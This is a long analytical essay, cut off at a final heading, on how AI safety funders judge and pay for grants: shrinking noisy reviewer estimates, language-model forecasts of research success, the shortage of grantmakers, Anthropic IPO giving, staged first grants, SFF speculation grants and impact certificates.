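Suppose the average project returns $1 per dollar, a reviewer estimates that one will return $9, and the noise in reviewers' estimates has three times the variance of the projects' true returns. The funder should keep only 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the $8 gap between the estimate and the average, which lowers the estimate from $9 to $3. This much noise is realistic, since it gives a single review a reliability of 0.25, about the same as in the Norwegian data. If four reviewers with independent errors averaged $9, the funder should lower the estimate only to about $5.60.

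If every estimate is equally noisy, adjusting the estimates toward the average leaves the ranking unchanged but may push some projects below the bar. The ranking can change when some projects are harder to judge than others. Suppose a reviewer estimates that a more familiar project will return $5 per dollar, and the noise in that estimate has a third of the variance of projects' true returns. The funder should keep three quarters of the gap between the estimate and the $1 average, which lowers the estimate to $4. The familiar project now ranks above the speculative one, even though its original estimate was little more than half as high.

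This argument against speculative grants depends on the assumption that project values follow a bell curve. Under a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that a very high estimate is probably a mistake. If a few projects are worth far more than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be right.

The example pool has this shape, with ten projects worth $5 million and 190 worth nothing. Suppose again that the noise has three times the variance of the true values. A project estimated at $5 million then has a 64% chance of being a hit, so its expected value is $3.2 million. A funder using the bell-curve formula would cut the estimate to about $1.4 million.

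The formula cuts middling estimates too little. It reduces an estimate of $2 million to $690,000, but the correct figure is about $130,000, because the project is most likely a poor one whose estimate was too high by chance. A hits-based funder should therefore discount the few proposals that look extraordinary less than the formula implies, and the many that look fairly good much more.

All of this assumes that reviewers' errors follow a bell curve. If reviewers occasionally overestimate a bad idea by a huge amount, some of the highest estimates will be mistakes. A funder can sometimes identify these by asking a second person to make an estimate without seeing the first. The funder won't learn much if that person has already heard why the first reviewer is excited.

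### Predictions from language models

Language models could eventually provide a second opinion cheaply. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tests whether a model can read a research goal and two competing ideas and predict which idea will do better on a set of benchmarks. Wen and colleagues suspected that language models could beat human experts, because a model can learn from far more papers than a person can read.

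Two ordinary models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing on the test, even with a tool that found related papers. Newer models may well do better, but a funder can't assume that a model can predict results just because it writes convincing reviews.

Training language models on the results of past comparisons between research ideas seems to help them predict which ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained this way matched or beat much larger general-purpose ones. The comparison results came from public leaderboards, which contain some errors, and covered only research on language processing. The paper proposes using such models to make shortlists but doesn't measure how well that would work.

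This is promising for a funder with 800 applications and a week to read them, but the task is much easier than judging grants because both ideas in each pair aim at the same goal and a benchmark shows which one did better. An alignment funder may have to compare a mathematical theory of agents with a training course, and no benchmark covers both. Applicants could also use the same models to revise their proposals until they score well, even if the research doesn't improve.

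If several funders used the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes. When one committee rejects a strange but important project, another can still fund it, but funders who share a model might all reject it. It would be safer to use a model to search for promising proposals among those that human reviewers have rejected. The funder could reread the ones the model picks and record how often it was right.

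### How far this applies to alignment

Grantmakers have a harder job than conference reviewers, who judge finished work, but they can learn more about the applicant. They can interview applicants, call references and ask what would happen if the first experiment failed. NeurIPS reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. In a small field, grantmakers may also have watched an applicant work for years, although this makes it easier to favour friends and people who think like them.

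Alignment proposals probably vary more in quality than the NIH applications in most of these studies, because an open call can attract anyone from a student with a vague idea to a professor with a working prototype. Reviewers should therefore find it easier to remove the weakest proposals. This is one reason figures like 0.54 are more relevant to the final choice between strong proposals than to a whole pool of alignment applicants.

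The biggest difference between medical and alignment research is in what counts as success. Citations are a poor measure of medical research, but NIH can at least check whether it leads to treatments that work. One alignment researcher argues that his field has no good way to tell whether it is making progress, and that nobody can test the most dangerous problems in advance. If so, bad work can become popular, and reviewers who learn from it will learn the wrong lessons. Others reply that this applies less to experimental work, such as studying the internal workings of existing models, where researchers find out fairly quickly whether a method works.

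Reviewers of alignment theory may therefore be less accurate than medical reviewers, and a funder would find it harder to notice. The same researcher's critics disagree about how carefully funders judge projects in practice. One says, based on conversations with funders, that most funding decisions in AI safety rest on superficial signs and that few grantmakers examine the technical details. This is one person's impression, but a funder could test part of it by sending a tenth of its applications to two separate teams, as NeurIPS did. If the teams chose very different projects, the funder would know that its choices depended heavily on who read the applications, but it would still have to wait to learn which team was right.

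## What careful review costs when grantmakers are scarce

Sending some applications to two teams would test a funder's judgement, but it would take hours they could spend on other grants. All vetting takes time away from other grants, and managers also have to spend time on the write-ups.

Applicants spend time too. If everyone in the example pool spent the 20 hours that Coefficient Giving usually asks of a grantee, the total would be 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Most of those hours would go into proposals that the funder rejects. The UK's Alignment Project avoided much of this waste by asking for a short form first.

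Review also takes weeks or months, during which a good idea can lose value and a good applicant can accept another job. When reviewers can't get through the queue, grant money goes unspent. This is probably the easiest drawback to overlook, because it doesn't appear in anyone's budget.

### The price of an hour

A grantmaker's salary can be a poor guide to what their time is worth. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI grantmakers at Coefficient, wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in May 2026 to recruit more of them. He expects a new hire to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. $30 million over 2,000 working hours is $15,000 in grants per hour.

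Unspent money is still available next year, so an hour spent granting $15,000 is worth the difference between what that money would do now and what it would do later. If grants return $1.30 of value per dollar this year but only $1 next year, each hour of a grantmaker's time is worth 30% of $15,000, or $4,500.

At that price, a 20-hour investigation costs $90,000. That nearly doubles the cost of a $100,000 grant but adds only 5% to the cost of an average Coefficient grant of $1.8 million. If waiting did no harm, the only cost would be the grantmaker's pay, which at $100 an hour would be $2,000 for the same investigation.

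In the example pool, good reviewers with a suitably low bar were worth about $26,000 per proposal when money was plentiful. That would pay for 260 hours of review at $100 an hour, but fewer than six hours at $4,500 an hour.

A funder that is short of money has no unspent cash, so another hour of a grantmaker's time can improve its choice of grants but can't increase the total it gives out. Careful review therefore holds up less grant money at these funders, which are also the ones that can least afford to waste a grant, provided they can find people to do it.

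### From scarce money to scarce grantmakers

In 2019, people in effective altruism were complaining that too few people could vet new projects. Over the next few years, the alignment researcher John Wentworth mostly heard grantmakers complain instead that they had money left over after funding everyone they found promising. The two problems are hard to tell apart from outside, because a funder with too few investigators will also know of too few good projects.

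Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that by July 2023 the situation had reversed, and money was now the limit. Grantmakers had told him that Lightspeed Grants, a recent funding round, received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't pay for all the grants it wanted to make. He stressed that this information was secondhand. He thought the change made grants for training and recruitment less attractive, because the field couldn't pay all the researchers it already had.

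One commenter blamed the collapse of FTX for leaving grantmakers with more applications than they could handle in the next few funding rounds. The FTX founder's charitable fund had given money away freely, which drew people into the field and encouraged new projects. Then the money disappeared and some promised grants never arrived, but the people were still in the field.

Even in 2023, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, seems to have been short of staff. Its employees told one commenter that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give out money fast enough. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar for grants after FTX collapsed, as funders do when money is tight. Both could be true, because a funder can save money for better opportunities later and still struggle to investigate the projects it would fund today.

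A commenter in the same discussion compiled figures showing that in 2022, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants worth more than $70 million in total, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 worth about $5 million. The commenter suspected that an established organisation could get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the fund, because both grants take a similar amount of administration. If so, a shortage of grantmakers hurts small projects most, even when there is plenty of money for them.

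By 2026 money was plentiful again, at least for Coefficient. Hazell estimates that Coefficient's programme staff working on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, and grew another 2 to 2.5 times by the end of 2025. But its technical AI safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025 alone.

### How many grantmakers there are

Hazell estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He says he has low confidence in this estimate, which took him 20 minutes. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises the total to perhaps 70 to 90.

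Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures, Coefficient's main source of funds, to give about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. The five funders in the earlier table gave about $461 million in 2025. Dividing these sums by Hazell's estimates gives the following averages.

| Money given in a year | 30 grantmakers | 60 grantmakers | 90 grantmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $461M (five funders, 2025) | $15M each | $8M each | $5M each |
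| $1B (Good Ventures, 2026) | $33M each | $17M each | $11M each |

The number in the bottom row is too low because it divides one donor's money among every funder's grantmakers. Still, a new hire who moves $30 million would be near the average, so Muehlhauser's figure is believable.

It is much less clear how much *extra* money a new hire moves. A grantmaker who takes over a large organisation's renewal can reach $30 million with one grant that a colleague would otherwise have handled. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, which would take almost 12 grantmakers a year at Muehlhauser's rate. A small staff can evidently distribute a lot of money through a few very large grants.

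The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on part-time evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as one, reports that each evaluator had more than 200 applications to consider in a nominal 30 hours. Giving every application equal time would leave less than nine minutes for each. In practice, evaluators skim most applications and spend longer on a few, and they may well work more than 30 hours. But if a dozen evaluators each worked only 30 hours in a round as large as the fund's 2025 round, they would direct $34 million in 360 hours, or about $95,000 an hour.

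One major funder already reviews proposals much more lightly than Coefficient does. If its grants turn out nearly as well, Coefficient is spending too long on each one, but nobody has published the comparison.

### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The shortage of grantmakers could soon get worse. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

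Employees and the company have promised more. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports a TechCrunch estimate that includes about $80 billion in shares for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion pledged by employees, and $53 billion that the company may add to match their gifts. Anthropic matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. The estimate can't include all of the founders' $112 billion, because it counts only $23 billion in employee pledges.

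These sums depend on the share price and on people keeping their promises, and much of the money will go to other causes. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and the fund may also pay members of the public directly. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors give now and choose the charities later. A donor who doesn't know what to support can leave the money there for years.

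OpenAI's public offering is further away. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, the company ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety concerns. It had filed confidentially in June, and Mint expects the offering in 2027 (*ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*).

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI made about $41 million in grants in 2025 and ended the year with a stake in the company worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). That is about $1 in grants for every $4,000 it held. A foundation can't easily spend shares in a private company, so the ratio is a poor measure of its generosity, but it shows how much smaller a funder's grants can be than its wealth.

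Even a small share of the new money would require many more grantmakers. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the wealth of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 2% of that went to AI safety, funders would have another $740 million a year to place. They would need about 25 more grantmakers at Muehlhauser's rate, or 74 if each handled $10 million a year. Hazell's lower estimate puts the whole profession at 30 people.

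The FTX episode is a reason not to hire or start projects based on pledges alone. Anthropic's shares are real and now have a market price, so this money is more secure than FTX's was, but the price could still fall a long way before employees can sell.

### The argument of May 2026

Muehlhauser's post set off the most thorough public argument about whether grantmakers are the bottleneck. He wrote that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to in a round, and it had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

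Scott Alexander, a writer and occasional evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, couldn't see why the money had to wait. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund hires people like him for a month or two, and they send millions to such groups because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and that otherwise the fund is doing harm and ought to stop.

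Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular organisations, but he gave several reasons why a good one might still lack money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient, and money from other sources is harder to find. Its extra spending might do some good but fall short of Coefficient's bar. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when Coefficient didn't have the capacity to investigate again. Or it might be in the queue for a renewal. Julia Wise, another participant, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

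Only the last two of Muehlhauser's reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. More investigators wouldn't help a group that wants other donors, or one whose next project falls below the funding bar. Alexander's question has the most force for groups waiting to be investigated. If Coefficient has funded a group for years and thinks well of it, a partial payment now would probably do little harm, and staff could investigate the rest of the request when they had time.

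Muehlhauser was less sure about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. He didn't know many of the recent recipients. In some cases he had information that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. A commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund why it hasn't paid for a given project. A project that Coefficient hasn't reviewed is a much better prospect for another funder than one it has reviewed and turned down.

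Marcus Abramovitch doubted that grantmakers are scarce. He extrapolated earlier estimates to about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker would cover fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants, and renewals should be quick. He expected that a grantmaker could handle much more.

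A Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio measured the wrong thing. They said it counts people who already have jobs in the field, while much of a grantmaker's work is bringing in people who don't. They added that renewals can also involve helping a group expand, hire or change its plans. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, because a count of people who might join could include nearly everyone alive. He added that if a field has money but too few good projects, its grantmakers may need to run projects themselves.

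Another participant thought the ratio was low compared with other fields, such as space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages and only specialists can judge them. He asked how much AI safety funders use part-time outside reviewers, the standard way to clear such a backlog. These comparisons don't settle much, because the right number of grantmakers depends on how much work each grant needs, which is itself in dispute.

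Buhl asked why Coefficient should hire more grantmakers instead of examining grants less closely, given how much time its grantmakers spend forming their own detailed view of each one. Hazell replied in late June that his impression was that funders had already become less rigorous than they were a year before. He said this didn't fully answer the question, and that he might not have seen enough to be sure. Muehlhauser didn't reply to Buhl.

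### Less rigour or more people

A funder short of hours should usually review more proposals less closely. Suppose a grantmaker has 400 hours for the example pool of 200 proposals, and each dud does about $158,000 of harm, the level at which funding the whole pool would produce no net gain. At 20 hours per proposal, the grantmaker can review only 20, which contain one hit on average. If the grantmaker approves the usual 70% of hits and 20% of duds, the expected net gain is $2.45 million.

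At two hours per proposal, the grantmaker can review all 200. If this quicker review still approves 20% of the duds, it does better than careful review as long as it approves more than 25% of the hits, which is barely better than chance. If it approves half of the hits, the net gain is $14.7 million.

This assumes that the harm is spread evenly across the duds. A two-hour review could easily miss a project capable of severe damage, so proposals with that potential still need a separate check. Quick review also produces many more grants, 43 here instead of four or five. One commenter noted that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. A funder that saves time on investigation may therefore need more people to handle the paperwork.

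Coefficient's best answer to Buhl is probably active grantmaking, in which staff design a project and recruit someone to run it. Muehlhauser expects his team to spend most of its new staff time on this and on the strategy behind it. His example is a credible project to score AI companies on their conduct, which nobody suitable had applied to start. Reading applications faster can't produce a project that nobody has proposed. But active grantmaking also means that some applications go unread, since Coefficient had already closed a call for AI governance proposals to free up staff for it.

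Whether active grantmaking justifies its cost depends on how much better the resulting projects are. Suppose staff spend 600 hours creating an organisation that receives $3 million. At $4,500 an hour, their time costs $2.7 million, so the grant has to return at least $1.90 per dollar to match ordinary grantmaking. If half of these attempts fail because staff can't find a founder, each successful grant has to return at least $2.80 per dollar.

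Muehlhauser says Coefficient has had strong success with active grantmaking so far. Aaron Scher, commenting in July, wanted much more evidence before believing it. He thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants, and expected active grantmaking to be hard because building up a field usually is. Others could name organisations that began this way, but there is no public count of failed searches or of the hours staff spent on them. Buhl added that it is hard to convey a vision to a founder, and to find one talented enough who isn't already doing something as good. In Buhl's experience, someone with a good idea usually does better to start the organisation themselves.

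The figures therefore support the claim that very few people direct a great deal of money, and Hazell's account supports the claim that some good proposals wait too long. While at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar get rejected or delayed because nobody had time for them. The figures don't establish that hiring more investigators to review proposals carefully is the best response. Hazell and Muehlhauser were both recruiting when they wrote, and both had done the job they were promoting, so they have good information about the work but also a reason to think it is valuable.

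Coefficient's hiring is also hard to reconcile with the size of the shortage. More than 1,500 people had applied, according to a rejection email that an anonymous applicant later posted. Muehlhauser explained that many hiring rounds end with too few people above the bar, and that the bar is high partly because managers' time is also scarce. Commenters asked why Coefficient didn't lower the bar or hire more managers.

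On the earlier assumptions, a year of a grantmaker's time is worth $9 million. A candidate who had a one in five chance of being that good, and if not, would add nothing, would be worth $1.8 million a year before pay and training. Either Coefficient is rejecting people it should hire, or an additional grantmaker adds much less than the $30 million figure implies. Hazell thinks Coefficient has probably been too slow to hire. But he also points out that a manager can check a researcher's paper before it goes out, whereas a grantmaker's bad judgement is hard for a busy manager to spot. The risk that a poor hire would make harmful grants could justify some of the caution.

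### Cheaper ways to review

Funders can save time by asking experts to nominate people. For example, a funder could ask 20 researchers to spend an hour each choosing two candidates, then spend two hours reviewing each of the 40 nominees. This would take 100 hours, compared with 400 for reviewing the whole example pool at the same pace. If 15% of the nominees are hits, compared with 5% of the pool, the funder would see six of the ten hits.

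It never sees the other four, which are likely to come from people the experts don't know. A small open call alongside the nominations would catch some of them. The experts may also be too busy. A commenter on Wentworth's post had heard of professors who had no good way to spend the money when rich donors came to them for advice, and another guessed that most were already mentoring as many people as they could.

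Funders can also share applications. If 200 applicants each apply to four funders and spend ten hours on each application, they spend 8,000 hours in total, while a common form would take 2,000. The funders could share references, budgets and legal checks too. People would still have to read the applications, and one such scheme, the Nonlinear Network, had more than it could handle in 2023.

Sharing a verdict is riskier than sharing facts. If four funders judge a proposal independently, and each approves 70% of hits and 20% of duds, a hit has a 99% chance of at least one approval and a dud has a 59% chance. If all four rely on one reviewer with the same approval rates, those chances fall to 70% and 20%. Where projects can't do much harm and money is plentiful, funders should share information but decide separately.

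Outside reviewers could also take on part of the work. Peter Slattery suggested that Coefficient let more people try grantmaking part-time or with very small grants, track how they do, and give bigger budgets to the best. This would test them on real decisions without a demanding application process, though somebody would still have to judge their results, which may take years to appear. Language models might eventually help sort applications, but nobody has yet shown that they can choose alignment grants well.

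Perhaps the most promising way to save time is to have one person choose the projects and another choose who runs them. Hazell lists spotting gaps in the field and judging people among the skills of a good grantmaker, and few people are excellent at both. A researcher who understands AI safety could write down which projects the field needs and what would count as success. Someone who has hired people or started organisations could then decide who should run each project, without needing years in the field.

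This also avoids repeating work. Suppose a grantmaker spends 20 hours investigating each application, 15 on whether the project is worth doing and five on whether the applicant can do it. If ten people apply to run the same project, investigating each application separately takes 200 hours. If one specialist assesses the project once and a recruiter assesses the ten people, the total is 65 hours.

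The division works best when the task is clear in advance, as with an outside auditor of AI companies or a training course. It suits speculative research much less, because the idea often exists only in the applicant's head and its value depends on who pursues it. MATS seems to have grown out of a grant for something else, so a specialist who had listed the projects worth funding in 2019 might well have left it out.

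## Small first grants and payment after results

A funder that can't tell from a proposal whether a project will work can pay the applicant to try it for a few months. In staged funding, many projects get a small first grant and only the promising ones get the rest of the money. Most failures then cost much less, and the funder sees some work before making the larger payments.

### A first $20,000

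Suppose the funder gives every proposal in the example pool $20,000, which costs $4 million. It then looks at what people did with the money and gives another $80,000 to 90% of the hits and 20% of the duds. These second grants go to 9 hits and 38 duds and cost $3.76 million. Those 9 hits are worth $45 million, so the net gain is about $37.2 million. Funding everything in full nets $30 million. Reviewing proposals on paper nets $30.5 million with the strict bar and $35.3 million with the best one.

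Compared with funding everything, the funder saves about $12.2 million on the 152 duds it drops and loses one hit. Staging only works if the funder learns something from the first grant that it couldn't learn from the proposal. If it continues 70% of hits and 20% of duds, the same rates as paper review, the net gain falls to $27.4 million, which is worse than either alternative because the funder has spent $4 million to learn what it could have learned by reading the proposals. If it still continues 20% of duds, staging beats funding everything only if it keeps more than 75% of the hits, and beats paper review at the best bar only if it keeps more than 86%.

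The first stage also has to be cheap and quick. If people need $50,000 of the $100,000 to show anything useful, the net gain falls to about $32.7 million. If hits lose their value over three years, as in the earlier example of short timelines, leaving people idle for three months while the funder decides reduces the gain by another $3.75 million. The funder could avoid this loss by making the first grant last until the decision.

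Staging does worse than paper review when money is scarce. With $4.5 million, the funder can start about 116 projects, but it spends more than half the money on first grants and gets about 5 hits. Paper review yields 7 hits for the same sum.

The two methods work better together. Suppose the funder first screens all 200 proposals with the looser bar, which removes half the duds and few of the hits. It then gives first grants to the remaining 104, continues 27 of them, and gets about 8 hits for $4.3 million. This assumes that the funder makes different mistakes when judging first-grant results than when judging proposals. A confident applicant who writes a good proposal may also write a good progress report, in which case reviewing the report would add less.

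Someone also has to read the progress reports. Staging the whole pool gains about $36,000 per project over funding everything, which easily covers the reviewer's time at $100 an hour. But at $4,500 an hour, the earlier estimate for a funder short of grantmakers, eight hours of review per project would use up almost the whole gain.

### Rapid grants in practice

BlueDot runs the largest programme of small first grants in the field. By late November 2026, according to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, it had awarded $4.3 million through 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200 each. It asks applicants for a worthwhile direction, evidence that they can make progress, and a clear use for the money.

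The programme began with people on BlueDot's courses who couldn't afford the computing power their projects needed. BlueDot approved specific expenses and then reimbursed them. BlueDot's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* covers the first 77 grants, which averaged roughly $650. Most paid for computing or for access to commercial AI models, so that people could test models, train small ones or repeat published safety research, but BlueDot thought some of its best grants were for other things. It concluded that the programme had worked and raised the limit to $10,000, and later $20,000. It also sometimes approached people already doing good work and suggested they apply.

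That is BlueDot's impression, as it gave no measure of what the 77 projects achieved. It doesn't seem to have published one since, although it now requires a short report from every grantee within 60 days after the project ends. With more than 1,300 grants, even a simple count of how many people finished, published something or found a job in the field would be useful. The closest public evidence is Sempere's study of 23 Long-Term Future Fund grants, most of which were several times larger than BlueDot's.

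BlueDot also offers larger grants of $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 84 of these for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, 11 for media work and 19 for starting projects or organisations. Applicants don't need a rapid grant first, so the larger grants aren't formally a second stage. If every larger grant had gone to a different rapid grantee, about 8% of rapid grantees would have received one, compared with 24% who advance in the staged version of the example pool. Some rapid grantees may have gone on to other funders, and many probably needed only a few hundred dollars of computing.

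In 2026, the platform grantmaking.ai launched a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, with applications due for priority review on 13 July and decisions planned by 28 July. Manifund, which helps with payments, lists Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch as the first reviewers. Recipients agree to post short public updates every quarter, which should eventually make this round easier to judge than most. Also in 2026, the AI researcher Leo Gao started a programme for ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, launching it the day he asked Manifund for help. He soon made ten grants of $10,000, mainly for technical safety work. Neither programme seems to have published results yet, and few of the projects have had time to produce any.

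Large funders can pay for computing quickly too. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million and promised faster decisions on some grants for research expenses such as computing and access to models. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Small grants would then usually require only a fuller plan and a short video call. However, "small" was relative to a range of $50,000 to $5 million for most grants, and Open Philanthropy expected most decisions to take about two months. The 300-word application was only a stage of review, and passing it brought no funding.

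Computing grants work well in stages. An experiment on a small model may cost a few hundred dollars, and its results can show whether a larger version is worth paying for. The funder can also check fairly easily that the money was spent on computing. Theory and long fieldwork are rarely as easy to split into stages.

### What a few months can't show

A researcher can run a small experiment in three months, but one developing a new theory may still have only notes to show. If the funder continues only projects with visible results, it will favour work that produces them quickly. In the version of the example pool with one hit worth $41 million and nine worth $1 million, suppose each ordinary hit has a 90% chance of being continued but the big one has only a 40% chance. Staging then nets about $16.8 million, compared with $30 million from funding everything. Staging nets more than funding everything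 only if the big hit's chance of being continued is above 72%.

A funder with a strict rule about progress might have stopped funding Redwood Research in 2023. It could instead ask whether grantees learned quickly, noticed their mistakes and changed course sensibly, but that takes more judgement than counting papers.

Even successful projects often change direction. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a follow-up on small grants from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a team that developed statistical methods for clinical trials. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety and published work on attacks against language models and on how the models work internally. A funder who compared these results with the original plan would have concluded that the team had abandoned its medical project.

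Small grants also don't support anyone for long. Even BlueDot's largest rapid grant covers about five weeks of work at $200,000 a year. That is enough for a student who needs computing or someone testing an idea at weekends, but someone who has to quit a job first can't rely on it for a year's income. If grantees have a one in four chance of continuing at the second stage, the funding will mostly attract people with savings or a job to go back to.

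Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round run by the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, tried to make ordinary grants faster instead of smaller. It accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million on a form meant to take one or two hours, and promised answers within 60 days. Applicants who couldn't wait could ask for a "venture grant" within 14 days. Oliver Habryka, who ran the round, complained that donors often waited to see whether someone else would fund a project first, which left projects uncertain for months.

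The round was planned at $5 million but ended up recommending $9.62 million for about 95 recipients, or roughly $100,000 each (SFF, 2023). The recommendations came in two tranches. The second can't have been mainly a reward for early progress, because more than two dozen recipients got nothing in the first. The round didn't run again. It had taken about eight months of staff time and $20,000 for each of five evaluators. Its organiser later thought that repeating it would need about $500,000 a year, so it would require a funder willing to pay that much, though this is only about 5% of what the round gave away.

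### Speculation grants

Lightspeed took the idea for its 14-day grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main funding round takes six to eight months. In 2022, SFF gave about 20 volunteers a combined budget of $4 million to make faster grants, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, about 40 of these "speculators" had a combined budget of about $20 million (SFF, 2025).

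Speculators recommend grants but never own the money. Suppose Alice can recommend up to $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for a project at the Beta Institute. SFF arranges that grant at once, and Alice has $150,000 left to recommend. The institute still has to submit a full application, which the evaluators in the next main round judge along with everyone else's.

If they decide that the institute should get $120,000 in total, it gets another $70,000 on top of the $50,000 it has already received. If they recommend only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. The early grant therefore protects the institute against a disappointing result, and the donor, Jaan Tallinn, bears the cost.

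SFF then adjusts Alice's budget. The evaluators, excluding Alice if she is one of them, estimate what her $50,000 was worth compared with the best dollar in the round. In SFF's example, they put it at $33,000. Tallinn also decides how much to spend in total on refilling speculators' budgets, and here his choice triples the figure to $99,000. Alice now has $249,000, more than she started with. If the evaluators had thought her grant worthless, she would have stayed at $150,000.

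Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in 2026, has a simpler rule. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $60,000, the first $10,000 goes back to the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $50,000. If the round awards nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller.

Either way, an applicant can get an answer without waiting for the round. An SFF speculator can decide within a week, although SFF (2026) warns that payment to a charity usually takes about 20 working days and sometimes months longer. Speculation grants have also become the main way into the round. SFF says in its 2026 announcement that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.

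In the 2023 round, the early grants often differed from what evaluators later recommended. SFF lists 12 speculation grants worth $3.7 million. The later recommendations from Tallinn's money covered only about $2 million of that, and seven of the 12 grants were larger than the amounts evaluators supported. Lightcone Infrastructure received $250,000 early and was later recommended for $410,000. MATS received $885,000 early, but its later recommendations totaled about $346,000.

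These gaps don't prove that the speculators chose badly. Evaluators may recommend less because another donor is paying, as happened with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which got a large recommendation from the Future of Life Institute in the same round. MATS's record since then suggests that the speculator may well have been right and the evaluators too cautious. SFF lets speculators fund projects the evaluators are unlikely to value, but they will usually have less to spend next time, so a speculator who wants a bigger budget has to predict what the evaluators will like.

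Speculation grants also test a project much less than staged funding does. A second group of evaluators reviews the proposal within months, often before there are many results, and SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards. The second review is useful, but nobody has yet found out whether the research worked.

### Paying for results

Retroactive funding pays for a project after it has finished, and only if it succeeded, so someone else has to cover the costs until then. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares the arrangement to venture capital for charity. A founder sells shares in a project, known as impact certificates, to investors hoping for a profit. If the project succeeds, a foundation or other donor buys the certificates for what the results are worth, and if it fails, the investors lose their money.

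Suppose investors fund the whole example pool for $20 million. The final funder has to pay $2 million for each of the ten hits just for the investors to break even. It then gets $50 million of value for $20 million, the same as if it had funded every project itself. The market has moved the risk to the investors but hasn't improved the projects.

Investors will also want a return for the risk and the wait. Suppose they choose as well as the earlier reviewers and fund 45 projects, 7 of them hits. If they wait three years and want 20% a year, the funder has to pay them about $7.8 million instead of the $4.5 million the projects cost. The funder's net gain falls from $30.5 million to $27.2 million. If the investors instead find nine of the hits along with the same 38 duds, the net gain rises to about $36.9 million. So the case for an impact market depends on investors knowing things that grantmakers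 don't.

Impact Markets, a three-person team that built an online marketplace for certificates, expected investors to come from many countries and social networks and to know about small projects that no foundation would find. The team also argued that a funder whose grants succeed 10% of the time would have a tenth as many projects to examine if it paid after results. This estimate is optimistic for alignment, because someone still has to work out which 10% succeeded, and people with failed projects will also claim success.

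There is very little evidence from AI safety itself. Impact Markets ran a small prize contest on the Effective Altruism Forum and called it a toy experiment. A somewhat better test involved forecasting projects, where results are easier to compare. In Manifold's *Austin's Scores*, a judge who put dollar values on finished projects said he could imagine doubling or halving any of the values, though he was more confident about the projects' order. He also found himself influenced by how much time and money people had put in, and knew no good way to avoid it.

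That last problem could ruin the market. If a judge valued each hit in the example pool at the $100,000 it cost, investors who had spent $20 million on the pool would get back $1 million. A retroactive round outside AI safety may have been too generous. According to Cervone's *Reflections on Filecoin's first round of RetroPGF*, it paid 99 of the 106 eligible projects connected with Filecoin, a data-storage network. The amounts may have varied a lot, but a funder who wants investors to search for rare successes can't pay nearly every project well.

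Certificates also work badly when a project changes direction. Impact Markets said the original certificate wouldn't cover a project that turned into something else. The clinical-trials team that moved into AI safety would have had nothing to sell, and neither would the investors in a Stanford course that grew into MATS.

### When a harmful gamble pays

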